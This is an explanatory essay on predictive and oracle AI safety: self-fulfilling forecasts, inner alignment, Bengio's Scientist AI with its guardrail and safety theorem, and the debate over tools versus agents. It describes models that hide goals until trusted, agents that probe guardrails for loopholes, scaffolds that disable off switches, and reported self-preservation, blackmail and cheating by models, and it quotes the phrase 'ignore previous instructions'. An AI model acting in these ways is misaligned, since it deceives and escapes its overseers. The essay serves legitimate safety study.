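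For the newspaper's first bank, suppose the chance of a run is 10% when no forecast appears, and an erasure occurs on one question in a hundred. If the score is negative squared error, an answer of 95% has an expected reward of 0.01 × −(0.10 × 0.05² + 0.90 × 0.95²), or about −0.0081. An answer of 10% has an expected reward of −0.0009, the highest possible, so the oracle has no incentive to cause a run.

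But 10% is correct only if nobody reads the forecast. Once the newspaper prints it, the chance of a run rises to 20%. The result is worse if the bank is already shaky and has a 60% chance of a run without a forecast. The oracle then answers 60%, and the newspaper prints it. This makes depositors panic and raises the chance to 95%, even though the oracle had nothing to gain from the panic.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, a company's profit was a fixed number from 0 to 25. If people read it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. During training, the error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8.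 A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), but training did not reward the network for finding it.

This limitation can be useful when the question is about a danger. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-negating prophecies, because a warning is meant to prevent what it describes. A regulator who learns that a bank will probably fail if nobody acts can privately lend it money. The paper also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers.

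In the original design, the oracle learns only from erasures, and each erasure requires a real test. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to try the treatment after the erasure without having seen the answer. People also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. Hubinger and colleagues consider this problem hard to avoid once many AI systems are predicting one another, and conclude that one would probably have to ask about worlds without powerful AI.

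Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This might prevent it from persuading people to release it, but it would not protect the bank. If the newspaper asks whether there will be a run and rewards a correct answer, the oracle does better by saying "yes", which is right 95% of the time, than "no", which is right only 80% of the time. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this type of question, where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

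### A goal-seeking process inside the model

A model trained only to predict may still have goals, because training scores its outputs and not the process that generates them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility that this process is itself an optimiser. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger explained that they mean a system that internally searches through possibilities according to some objective. This objective could differ from the one used in training, and researchers call the problem of making the two match "inner alignment".

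The agent that kept collecting keys it didn't need had learned the wrong goal, but its designers could see that at once. A goal-seeking system that understood its situation would be harder to detect. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* describes how such a system could deliberately predict well on all the training and test data and give up accuracy only after people relied on it.

More data of the same kind would not expose a disguised goal-seeker. Suppose that before seeing any data, the engineers consider an honest predictor 1,000 times as likely as a disguised one. For each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two models gave it. If both models give every word in the training data the same probability, that ratio is always 1, and the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after a trillion words. The odds therefore depend on how likely training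 is to find each kind of model.

Researchers disagree about how likely it is that training a model to predict will give it other aims. Yudkowsky compares training to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people with many other aims. Pope replies that evolution shaped human learning only indirectly, through the genome, while engineers adjust the whole model directly. Hubinger and colleagues list many forms a language model's internals might take, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent that wants power. They think text prediction alone is relatively unlikely to produce the deceptive agent, because the prediction objective is so simple, and they hope interpretability can address the remaining risk. They call predictors the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, but they don't claim to have solved it.

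For pure predictors, the objection is still a conjecture. The blackmail experiments of 2025 and the Hugging Face attack of 2026 show that a model can understand its instructions and still do something else. But companies had trained those models further to act as assistants or agents, often with large amounts of RL. An equivalent test for a predictor would need a model with no such training and a way to examine its internal processes, because a disguised goal-seeker would by definition pass behavioural tests.

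### When the likeliest author is dangerous

A predictor with no aims may still write what someone with bad aims would write. This follows from janus's distinction between a simulator and its characters, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* works out the possible consequences for very capable systems.

Hubinger and colleagues want to use a predictor by conditioning it, which means giving it some observations and having it predict what would probably appear alongside them. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, it wrote an introduction to a purported solution. The model apparently treated ARC's name as evidence about the author, even though it had no solution to offer.

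As AI improves, the most likely author of excellent work may no longer be a person. An exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by humans in 1990 but by machines in 2022. In one test, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about AI and attributed it to "an AI writer" at the end. Hubinger and colleagues found this concerning, though they noted that the model's later training might have encouraged it to describe itself as an AI.

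Some invented numbers show how this becomes dangerous. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a hidden, hostile superintelligence already exists, and assumes that such a system could produce any document it liked. Someone asks for a document that people would produce with a probability of only 1 in 10,000. The probability that the hostile system wrote it is then

0.001 × 1 / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

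If there is a 1 in 10 chance that people would produce the document, the figure falls to about 1%. The more impressive the requested work, the more likely the predictor is to imitate something dangerous. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent itself. It would also be unwise to take advice from a human researcher who was doing their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write.

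Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to keep the predictor focused on human authors:

- One can ask about worlds in which advanced AI is unlikely, for example because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But an improbable disaster also makes a hidden AI a more attractive explanation for what the predictor sees.
- Developers can train only on older data, from before capable AI existed. This leaves out much of what a useful system should know.
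- Developers can remove all AI-written text from the training data. Some would probably slip through, and a hostile AI could still get people to write what it wanted.
- Users can ask for less, and stop at work that some group of people could plausibly have done.

They think the last option can work up to roughly the best that any human group could achieve. Asking for anything better practically guarantees that the predictor will imitate an AI. They also describe a circularity in using predictions of the future to make AI safe. Asking is fairly safe if hostile AI is unlikely to exist in the future, but if it is likely to exist, the predictor may give answers that such an AI would write.

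The effect of authorship on a model's output is well established, as Andreas's experiments and GPT-3's answers to TruthfulQA showed. The idea that a predictor would imitate a hostile superintelligence well enough to cause a catastrophe is much more speculative, because the predictor would have to reason about hidden AIs in roughly this way and accurately predict what one would write.

### A harmless predictor in a loop

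Karnofsky's tools and agents differ only in their second step, so anyone with access to a tool can turn it into an agent by replacing that step. AutoGPT's developer has already done this with GPT-4.

AutoGPT depended on GPT-4's ability to write like a competent agent. But a scaffold can also use a predictor that never writes a plan, like the loop that tests order schedules against the hospital's forecast. Suppose a scaffold runs Omohundro's chess robot with such a predictor. The predictor correctly forecasts 410 wins under a plan that leaves the off switch alone and 495 under a plan that disables it. The predictor has no preference between the plans, but the scaffold picks the one with more forecast wins and disables the switch.

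Searching through forecasts also makes their errors more harmful. Suppose the hospital's loop compares a hundred order schedules that would each actually cost $10,000, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of $500. The loop picks the schedule with the lowest forecast, which will be about $1,250 too low on average. A pharmacist who looked up only one schedule would usually see a much smaller error.

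Some errors favour particular plans. Hubinger and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge, in which a predictor forecasts what a security camera will show. Its forecast is the same whether a diamond stays in its vault or a thief takes it and puts a screen in front of the camera. This matters little if people only watch the forecasts, but a loop that searches for plans with good camera footage may find one in which the diamond is stolen and the footage doesn't show it.

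The best reply to this objection is that the danger lies in the scaffold, which people can remove. A predictor without goals would not resist, and until the scaffold is removed, anyone can read the forecasts it acts on. This is an advantage over models like those behind the Hugging Face attack, whose RL training had reinforced persistence and cheating in the models themselves. Bengio and colleagues also propose using a predictor to block other systems' dangerous actions. But the reply assumes that whoever controls the predictor wants to keep it from acting. Its developer can guard the parameters against theft and refuse to connect it to the internet, but nothing about the predictor would stop a developer who wanted an agent.

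## How does the Scientist AI proposal try to build a predictor without goals?

The most detailed plan for a powerful predictor without goals is Scientist AI, a project led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the design without equations. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues revised the design and gave a mathematical argument that training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

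Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he founded the non-profit because of evidence that leading AI models were already deceiving people, cheating and trying to preserve themselves. LawZero began in June 2025 with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025). The 2026 paper acknowledges support from the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, among others.

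The 2025 paper proposes three uses for Scientist AI. It could help scientists form and test hypotheses, it could check the actions of AI agents before they take effect, and it could help researchers find out whether anyone can safely build a superintelligent agent. Since a new kind of model would take years to develop, Bengio and colleagues also planned to fine-tune an existing language model in the short term to explain what might go wrong with a request. In the long term, they want to train the system from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may also imitate their drives.

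### Separating claims from facts

When a base model trains on a web page that says a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, it becomes more likely to write the same thing. Scientist AI would train on a record that a certain website made this claim on a certain date. The record is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call this conversion "epistemic contextualization", and it gives every record in the training data one of two forms:

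- A communication act records that somebody said or wrote something, with the source, the place of publication and the date.
- A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation that somebody ran, or a proven statement.

By default, the proposal converts ordinary text into a communication act, a statement that someone said something. One of the paper's examples is that the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The conversion also works for text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false.

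Users can then ask either for the probability that the Flat Earth Society would make some claim or for the probability of the claim itself, which should reflect how likely it is to be true. Language models don't offer this choice as clearly, which is partly why GPT-3 repeated popular myths.

The separation is also meant to keep the system from picking up goals from the text it processes. The system treats a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as evidence about the story's author. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system receives a record that the page contains those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection against attacks that use such text, but they don't claim it would stop an attack on the labelling software.

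That software does not exist yet. The 2026 paper specifies what the labelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. This is a large gap, because a false claim mislabelled as a measurement would enter the training data as a fact. Most measurements also reach a dataset through people's reports, so the software would need a way to identify reliable reports.

### Estimating what is probably true

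The central component is the Predictor. It receives a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability, written Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any data, and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. The posterior is the probability of y given the data. The prior gives higher probability to theories with shorter descriptions. In the 2025 version, each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

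Suppose a supplier's brochure says that an antibiotic still works a year after its expiry date, and the prior probability of this is 50%. The supplier would print the claim with probability 90% if it were true and 60% if it were false, because the claim helps sales. The brochure then raises the probability only to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

If an independent laboratory then reports the same thing, the probability that the claim is true rises further. Suppose the laboratory would report this with probability 80% if the claim were true and 10% if it were false. The probability then goes from 60% to 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1), or 92%. The drug's real shelf life is a latent variable, a hidden fact that is not in the data but helps explain both documents.

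Another model, the Explainer, proposes latent variables that might matter to a question. If the question is whether a hospital will run short of a drug next month, the Explainer might propose a flu outbreak. The Predictor then estimates a 30% chance of an outbreak, and a 60% chance of a shortage with an outbreak and 10% without one. The overall chance of a shortage is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%. Users can read the proposed causes and ask about any of them. Whenever a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible causes. This requirement trains the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true on subjects where its only evidence is what people have said.

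The Predictor determines how probable a cause is, so the Explainer cannot give a cause much weight just by describing it persuasively. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes this as a generator whose output a neutral estimator checks.

Averaging over several theories is also meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one predicts that a drug combination will harm 40% of patients and the other predicts no harm. Ordinary training may settle on either theory. Averaging them gives a 20% chance of harm, which is a reason to run more tests before prescribing it.

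Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions about the real world, so a neural network has to approximate it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using GFlowNets, a method that trains a model to generate each option with probability proportional to its score. If three theories have scores of 6, 3 and 1, the model should generate them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a model trained to maximise the score might generate only the first. The theories can also produce artificial training examples, much as the rules of Go let AlphaZero generate its own games. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that computing power, rather than data, would limit the system's accuracy.

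It also acknowledges that researchers had used these methods only on short theories in narrow fields. The network might miss a good theory, which the paper compares to a visually impaired person trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. If the missing theory is the one that predicts harm, the system will be confident in a wrong prediction. In a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the Predictor could be trained with the standard procedure for neural networks, using a new objective that is lowest for the Bayesian predictor.

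### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please people amounts to training them to care about the effects of their answers. Scientist AI prohibits this with a rule that the 2026 paper calls consequence-invariance, under which training must never reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or would cause, once people use them.

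The rule covers more than RL. Suppose a newspaper publishes the forecasts of ten bank-run predictors for a year, and the developers keep the one with the smallest error. Choosing it this way breaks the rule, because a predictor that causes runs by announcing them can have a smaller error than one that keeps depositors calm. The developers may compare the ten only on old records that the predictors' forecasts could not have influenced.

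The 2025 paper suggested leaving the AI out of the questions, or asking about a world in which its answers had no effect. The 2026 paper instead requires the Predictor to answer questions about what would happen if it published a given forecast, but prevents those effects from influencing its training. For the newspaper's bank, a forecast of either 20% or 95% would come true if published. The scaffold has to choose between them using explicit criteria that people can inspect, such as which one leads to less harm.

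Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the rule. Take any two futures that have the same prior probability and the same past, and swap them. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats the swapped case exactly like the original one:

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Here σ is the swap, Qₜ is the predictor after training step t, and ν gives the probability that training moves from one predictor to the next. If training favoured predictors that bring about the first future, swapping the futures would change which predictors training favoured, and the two sides of the equation would differ.

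One of the paper's examples involves a number that moves one step left or right at a time. If the system publishes a higher probability for a step to the right, that step becomes more likely. Left and right are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z)

where b(z) is the amount by which its forecast of a step to the right, at position z, exceeds 50%. To steer the number towards 5 from every starting point, the predictor would have to push right both at 3 and at −3. The equation rules this out, because a push to the right at 3 requires an equal push to the left at −3.

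The predictor could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point this out and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a question has, which they don't analyse. This matters for real questions, because a future in which a company keeps its servers running and one in which it shuts them down are not mirror images in the way that left and right are.

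The paper proves that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. A partly trained predictor almost certainly isn't, because its errors will favour some futures over others, so the requirement applies to the training process. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement would be hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that they have not fully worked out how its formal version relates to the plain-language one.

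The rule also allows developers to add later observations to the dataset for the next training run. This could bring back the hospital forecaster's problem, in which low stock held down recorded use and each retraining lowered the forecast, even though nothing rewarded the forecaster for its influence. A predictor that modeled how low stock had limited the doctors could correct for this, but consequence-invariance alone does not guarantee that it would.

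### The guardrail

The Predictor's answers pass through a guardrail before anyone sees them. The guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds it:

excess risk = logit(p₁) − logit(p₀), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p₁ is the probability of harm if the system releases the answer, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. The logit of a probability is its log-odds. If the probability of harm is 2% with the answer and 1% without it, the excess is −3.89 − (−4.60), or about 0.70. The system withholds the answer if the excess reaches a threshold its designers chose, so it would withhold this answer at a threshold of 0.5 but release it at a threshold of 1.

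Because the measure is relative, an answer that raises the risk from 20% to about 34% also scores 0.70, although it adds 14 percentage points of risk instead of one. Designers who care about absolute risk would therefore need a stricter threshold when the risk is already high.

Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose a hundred answers each have an excess of 0.05 and these add up to 5. The odds of harm are then multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, which turns a 1% risk into a 60% risk even though every answer passed the test. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole series of answers. They don't show that the test on single answers keeps the total below this limit, so a developer would have to establish that separately. The test also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may not be true if the answer is a warning about a contaminated drug.

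The same method can serve as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions. In the 2025 version, the system considers every plausible interpretation of a safety rule and can reject an action if it breaks the rule under any of them. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, so that the agent can't easily get around it.

Bengio and colleagues leave it to the designers to define harm, which they can do by describing the harmful event in ordinary language. They concede that a description able to withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they argue that the designers' description need not be perfect, because training never optimises the Predictor against it. However, an agent might propose thousands of actions until one passes, and would then tend to find the guardrail's mistakes, just as the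 hospital's ordering loop tended to pick out its forecaster's errors. The guardrail also protects people only if the companies that run agents agree to use it, as the technology site BGR noted when LawZero launched.

### The safety bound

Although training aims at the honest posterior, it might still happen to produce a predictor that misleads people. The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance of this. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never giving any answers. The theorem states that

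P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define these two quantities, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when random settings determine what each predictor does. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band.

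Suppose at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training can make dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common. The bound is then

1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,000

These values are invented. Nobody has measured either quantity, and Bengio and colleagues write that neither can be computed directly in practice. If R_shell were one in a thousand, the same C_bad would give a bound of 1, which would make the theorem uninformative.

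Suppose training ends in one band with probability 30% and in another with probability 70%, and the dangerous fractions before training were one in a billion and one in five billion. If training raised each fraction by the full factor of 1,000, the total chance of a dangerous predictor would be 0.3 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.7 × 1/5,000,000, or about 0.44 in a million. The bound is higher, at one in a million, because it is calculated as if every band were as bad as the worst one. The proof of the bound takes only a few lines, so the argument for safety rests almost entirely on the reasons for thinking that the two quantities are small.

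For R_shell, the reason is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. According to the paper, the 1% is only illustrative and the theorem does not assume independence.

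The calculation is much less reassuring if the errors have a common cause. A predictor that never recognised emotional dependence as harmful might approve all 10,000 replies because of this one flaw. If 1% of predictors had the flaw, the dangerous fraction would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues require training to include plenty of questions about harm, so a flaw like this should increase the loss and put the predictor in a worse band. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. A flaw limited to one unusual kind of harm could have such a small effect.

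Consequence-invariance is the reason to expect C_bad to be small. Training provides no signal about which predictors are dangerous, so it could favour them only by accident. But this might not be very unlikely, because systems that plan internally might also predict more accurately, and training could favour them for that. If such systems also tended to have aims of their own, C_bad could be large even though training never rewarded predictions for their consequences.

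Researchers could test part of this by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. According to the paper, finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't use C_bad. As computing power increases without limit, the Predictor should approach the exact posterior, so the system is safe in the limit if a guardrail based on the exact posterior is adequate. This result doesn't guarantee safety for a system with a finite training budget.

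### Latent knowledge and agents

The bound covers only dangers that come from hidden aims in the Predictor. It excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power, misuse, and deliberately misleading datasets. It also measures safety by the posterior, so even a perfect Predictor will not warn about a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

The paper also only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer has to express its reasons in sentences, and the Predictor has to give these sentences consistent probabilities, which should bring out knowledge that the system can put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may also contain beliefs it can't express this way. They argue that a hidden aim would still do serious harm only through many coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on the size of R_shell and C_bad.

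In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says people can trust the system when it is highly confident because it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper supports the weaker claim that overconfident answers become vanishingly rare with enough training. An answer counts as overconfident if, for example, the Predictor gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask, which is most of what one would want it to show. Even then, the paper says, a trained system may be overconfident about some unusual questions.

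The theorem also does not cover agents that people build from the Predictor. The scaffold around the Predictor can have goals, search for information and call other models, and Bengio and colleagues leave safety arguments for such systems to future work. This omission matters more than it did in 2025, when the main proposal was to use Scientist AI without making it an agent. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Bengio now thinks the Predictor could become a capable agent. If LawZero builds one, its safety will depend on the scaffold and the guardrail, but the theorem will apply only to the Predictor.

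### Criticism and experiments

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online essay about the 2025 design, objects that a harmless system can give dangerous answers. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an agent to do it. The guardrail is supposed to block such answers, but it can do so only if the Predictor correctly predicts the harm the agent would do.

The essay also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. If hospitals that use more of a drug have more deaths, the drug may be killing patients, or these hospitals may treat sicker people. More such records won't show which is true. A commenter replied that other clues help, since causes generally come before effects and people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that a system relying on such descriptions would only index what people already know.

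Experiments provide the missing evidence, but the Predictor doesn't have to carry them out. In the 2025 plan, the system suggests experiments that would best distinguish between its theories, and people decide which to run. Suppose two theories are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. An experiment can't distinguish between them if both predict the same result. If one predicts a positive result with 90% probability and the other with 10%, the experiment removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty on average. The objection therefore shows that the training data must include experiments, but not that the Predictor needs goals. Waiting for people to approve and run each experiment could still make the system slower than an agent.

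Another objection in the essay is that a system trained on human writing may learn to play a malicious character. Labelling text as communication acts is meant to prevent this, but it depends on software that nobody has yet built.

On a LessWrong page about the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, a reader disputed the claim that the system would lack situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. The reader expected a powerful system to form hypotheses about itself. The 2026 paper largely accepts this point by requiring the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers. Its safety argument now depends only on training that gives the Predictor no stake in the results, rather than on the Predictor being ignorant of itself. Wiblin reports that other critics doubt whether the approach is technically sound and will be ready in time.

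Neither of the two main papers reports an experiment on a trained Scientist AI, but LawZero has published experiments on existing language models. In one, researchers switched off random parts of the models' internal activity or added noise to it, and the models could recognise these disturbances. Because developers also switch off random parts during training, the researchers discuss whether a model could work out that it is being trained. This possibility is a reason to distrust behavioural tests of current models.

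Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests for a future version. Researchers could ask the model for the probability that a claim is true and the probability that somebody would make it, and check that the answers differ when they should. They could also translate or reword a question to see whether the answer changes. Researchers could build an early version by training an existing language model further with the new objective. This would take much less computing power than training from scratch, but the model might keep some of the human habits that the full design is meant to avoid.

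## Can non-agentic systems compete with agents?

A safe predictor would protect nobody if companies and armies built agents instead. Karnofsky conceded in 2012 that agents might outcompete tools. The writer Gwern made a stronger case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he first published in 2016 and has since expanded. He argued that agents would be better than tools at both acting and learning.

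### Acting faster and learning better

Gwern's economic argument is about the people who check a tool's advice. It relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when only one of its steps gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the improved step takes, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. Suppose a hospital's program takes one minute to work out an order and a pharmacist takes nine minutes to check it. If engineers make the program 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.11 times faster. If the hospital then drops the check, the process becomes 1,000 times faster than it was originally. Each improvement in the program therefore makes the pharmacist's check a larger share of the total time.

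Speed matters most in fields such as high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in a firm's decisions, a better algorithm can at most double the firm's speed. Gwern expects firms in these fields to replace people, even with systems that are worse in other respects. He also thinks customers want results rather than advice. A traveller, for example, wants to reach her destination, and directions are only a substitute for that.

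The argument about learning is less familiar. A tool in Gwern's sense learns from whatever data people give it, while an agent can choose which data to collect and how long to work on each problem. Suppose researchers want to find the temperature at which a drug spoils, somewhere between 0 and 100 °C. To narrow the answer down to a tenth of a degree, they need around 2,000 tests if they pick temperatures at random, but only ten if they always test the middle of the remaining range, because 100/2¹⁰ is about 0.1.

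Gwern finds similar choices at every level of machine learning, from what part of an image a network examines to how engineers design the network. He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting and behave like a tool. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

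This proof covers performance but not safety, since an agent that could behave like a tool might not do so. The argument about learning also uses a very broad idea of agency. The procedure that halves the temperature range chooses its tests, but it has no preference about when the drug spoils and no reason to resist being switched off. Under Bengio and colleagues' strict test, a system could make many of the choices on Gwern's list without having a goal.

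### How Gwern's examples have held up

Chess is the clearest success. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

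Trading also fits the argument, though it shows the danger of removing people too. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost about $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. He also described a shortage of pilots to oversee military drones and predicted a slide towards full autonomy. By 2019, he reports, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards. These papers fit his prediction, but they are much weaker evidence than deployed weapons would be.

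YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a user would watch next, then switched to an RL algorithm called REINFORCE. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. She said the new system could lead users "toward a different state" instead of recommending what they already knew. This is good evidence that an agent can be worth more than a predictor to the company that runs it.

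Karnofsky had used Google Maps as his model of a tool, but Gwern calls it a possible "secret agent". He assumes that Google constantly tests versions on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, so the service as a whole would pursue those goals even though the route planner does not. He gives no direct evidence about how Google selects versions, so this remains a plausible guess.

AlphaGo supports the argument about learning, because it first learned to predict the moves in human games and then went well beyond that level by playing against itself. But the rules of Go determine the result of every move, so AlphaGo had a perfect simulator, and nothing similar exists for running a hospital.

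Automated network design has done less well so far. Gwern quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who suspected in January 2019 that automated search would replace all the field's recent hand-made tricks within ten years. That deadline has not passed, but the Transformer, a human-designed network published in 2017, still underlies most language models. It relies on attention, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Gwern counts attention as a form of action, yet GPT-3 learned to use it just by predicting words.

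In 2023, a writer on LessWrong revisited the predictions of Karnofsky and Gwern. The writer credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but judged that Gwern was ultimately proving right, because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. That verdict fits Gwern's economic argument well but his argument about learning less well, because the most general systems of the time had acquired nearly all their knowledge by predicting text that others had collected.

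### Can an oracle catch up?

Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) argues for oracles in reply to Gwern. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, assumes that someone has already built a safe oracle and asks only whether it could compete with agents. Byrnes argues that if the oracle isn't powerful enough, people can ask it how to build a better one, make the changes themselves, and repeat. They could also ask it how to design a safe agent.

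This answers the claim that oracles must stay weak, but people still carry out every round, so the delay that Amdahl's law describes remains. A rival that lets its system run the experiments may improve faster. Armstrong also points out that a tool's best plans tend to keep the tool involved. *Tools want to become agents* goes further, arguing that the best plan may be to let the tool act.

Byrnes added a note in 2022 that the post was old, had some errors and certainly did not reflect his current thinking. He did not say which arguments he had given up. His main arguments were about agreements to restrict agents and are easier to judge alongside later proposals for such agreements.

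### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task, as an alternative to a single powerful agent or oracle. Rohin Shah (2019), summarizing the report, describes a service as delivering bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a system may need to know a great deal about history and chemistry to translate well, but its task ends when it has translated the text.

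Some services are agents in this report's sense, such as a program that drives a car. Drexler's claim is that none of them needs an open-ended goal. He illustrates how services combine with engineering design. If a client wants a water pump, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. A conversational service turns the client's wishes and sketches into an informal description.
2. Another service turns this into technical specifications and returns to the client when something is unclear.
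3. Further services generate designs, simulate them and score them against the requirements, including ones that the client took for granted.
4. The system stores useful designs in a shared library.
5. People choose a design and build it, and developers use reports of how well it works to improve the services.

This collection can only replace a general agent if it can handle new tasks. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors, so that a program can find the services closest to a request. He cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds. If no existing service is close enough, a service designed to develop others trains a new one. Drexler concludes that the whole collection would be generally intelligent, so developers would gain little by combining the same abilities in a single self-modifying agent.

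Drexler also responds to the old worry that a tool would manipulate people through its advice. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to a client if she follows it, and she has a 40% chance of following it after an honest summary and a 90% chance after a flattering one. An adviser that maximises results would choose the flattering summary, because 0.9 × 10 is more than 0.4 × 10. Drexler would instead score advice by its value if the client follows it. That value is 10 with either summary, so flattery would not raise the adviser's score. He concedes that competition could undo this, since developers who are paid according to demand will favour advice that appeals to people.

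On speed, Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. He expects AI systems to take over tactical decisions such as missile guidance and trading, where a slower decision-maker loses. Strategic decisions usually leave time for thought, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. A leader under time pressure could choose quickly from a short list. Leaders also have a personal reason to keep their authority.

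### Objections to services

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo thought Drexler was probably right about the near future. He expected AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he saw a dilemma in Drexler's plan, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with an agent.

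One of Ngo's reasons is that many tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and this impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. He accepts that an advanced system may have parts, but thinks that parts whose roles people can specify will do worse than parts that training shapes freely.

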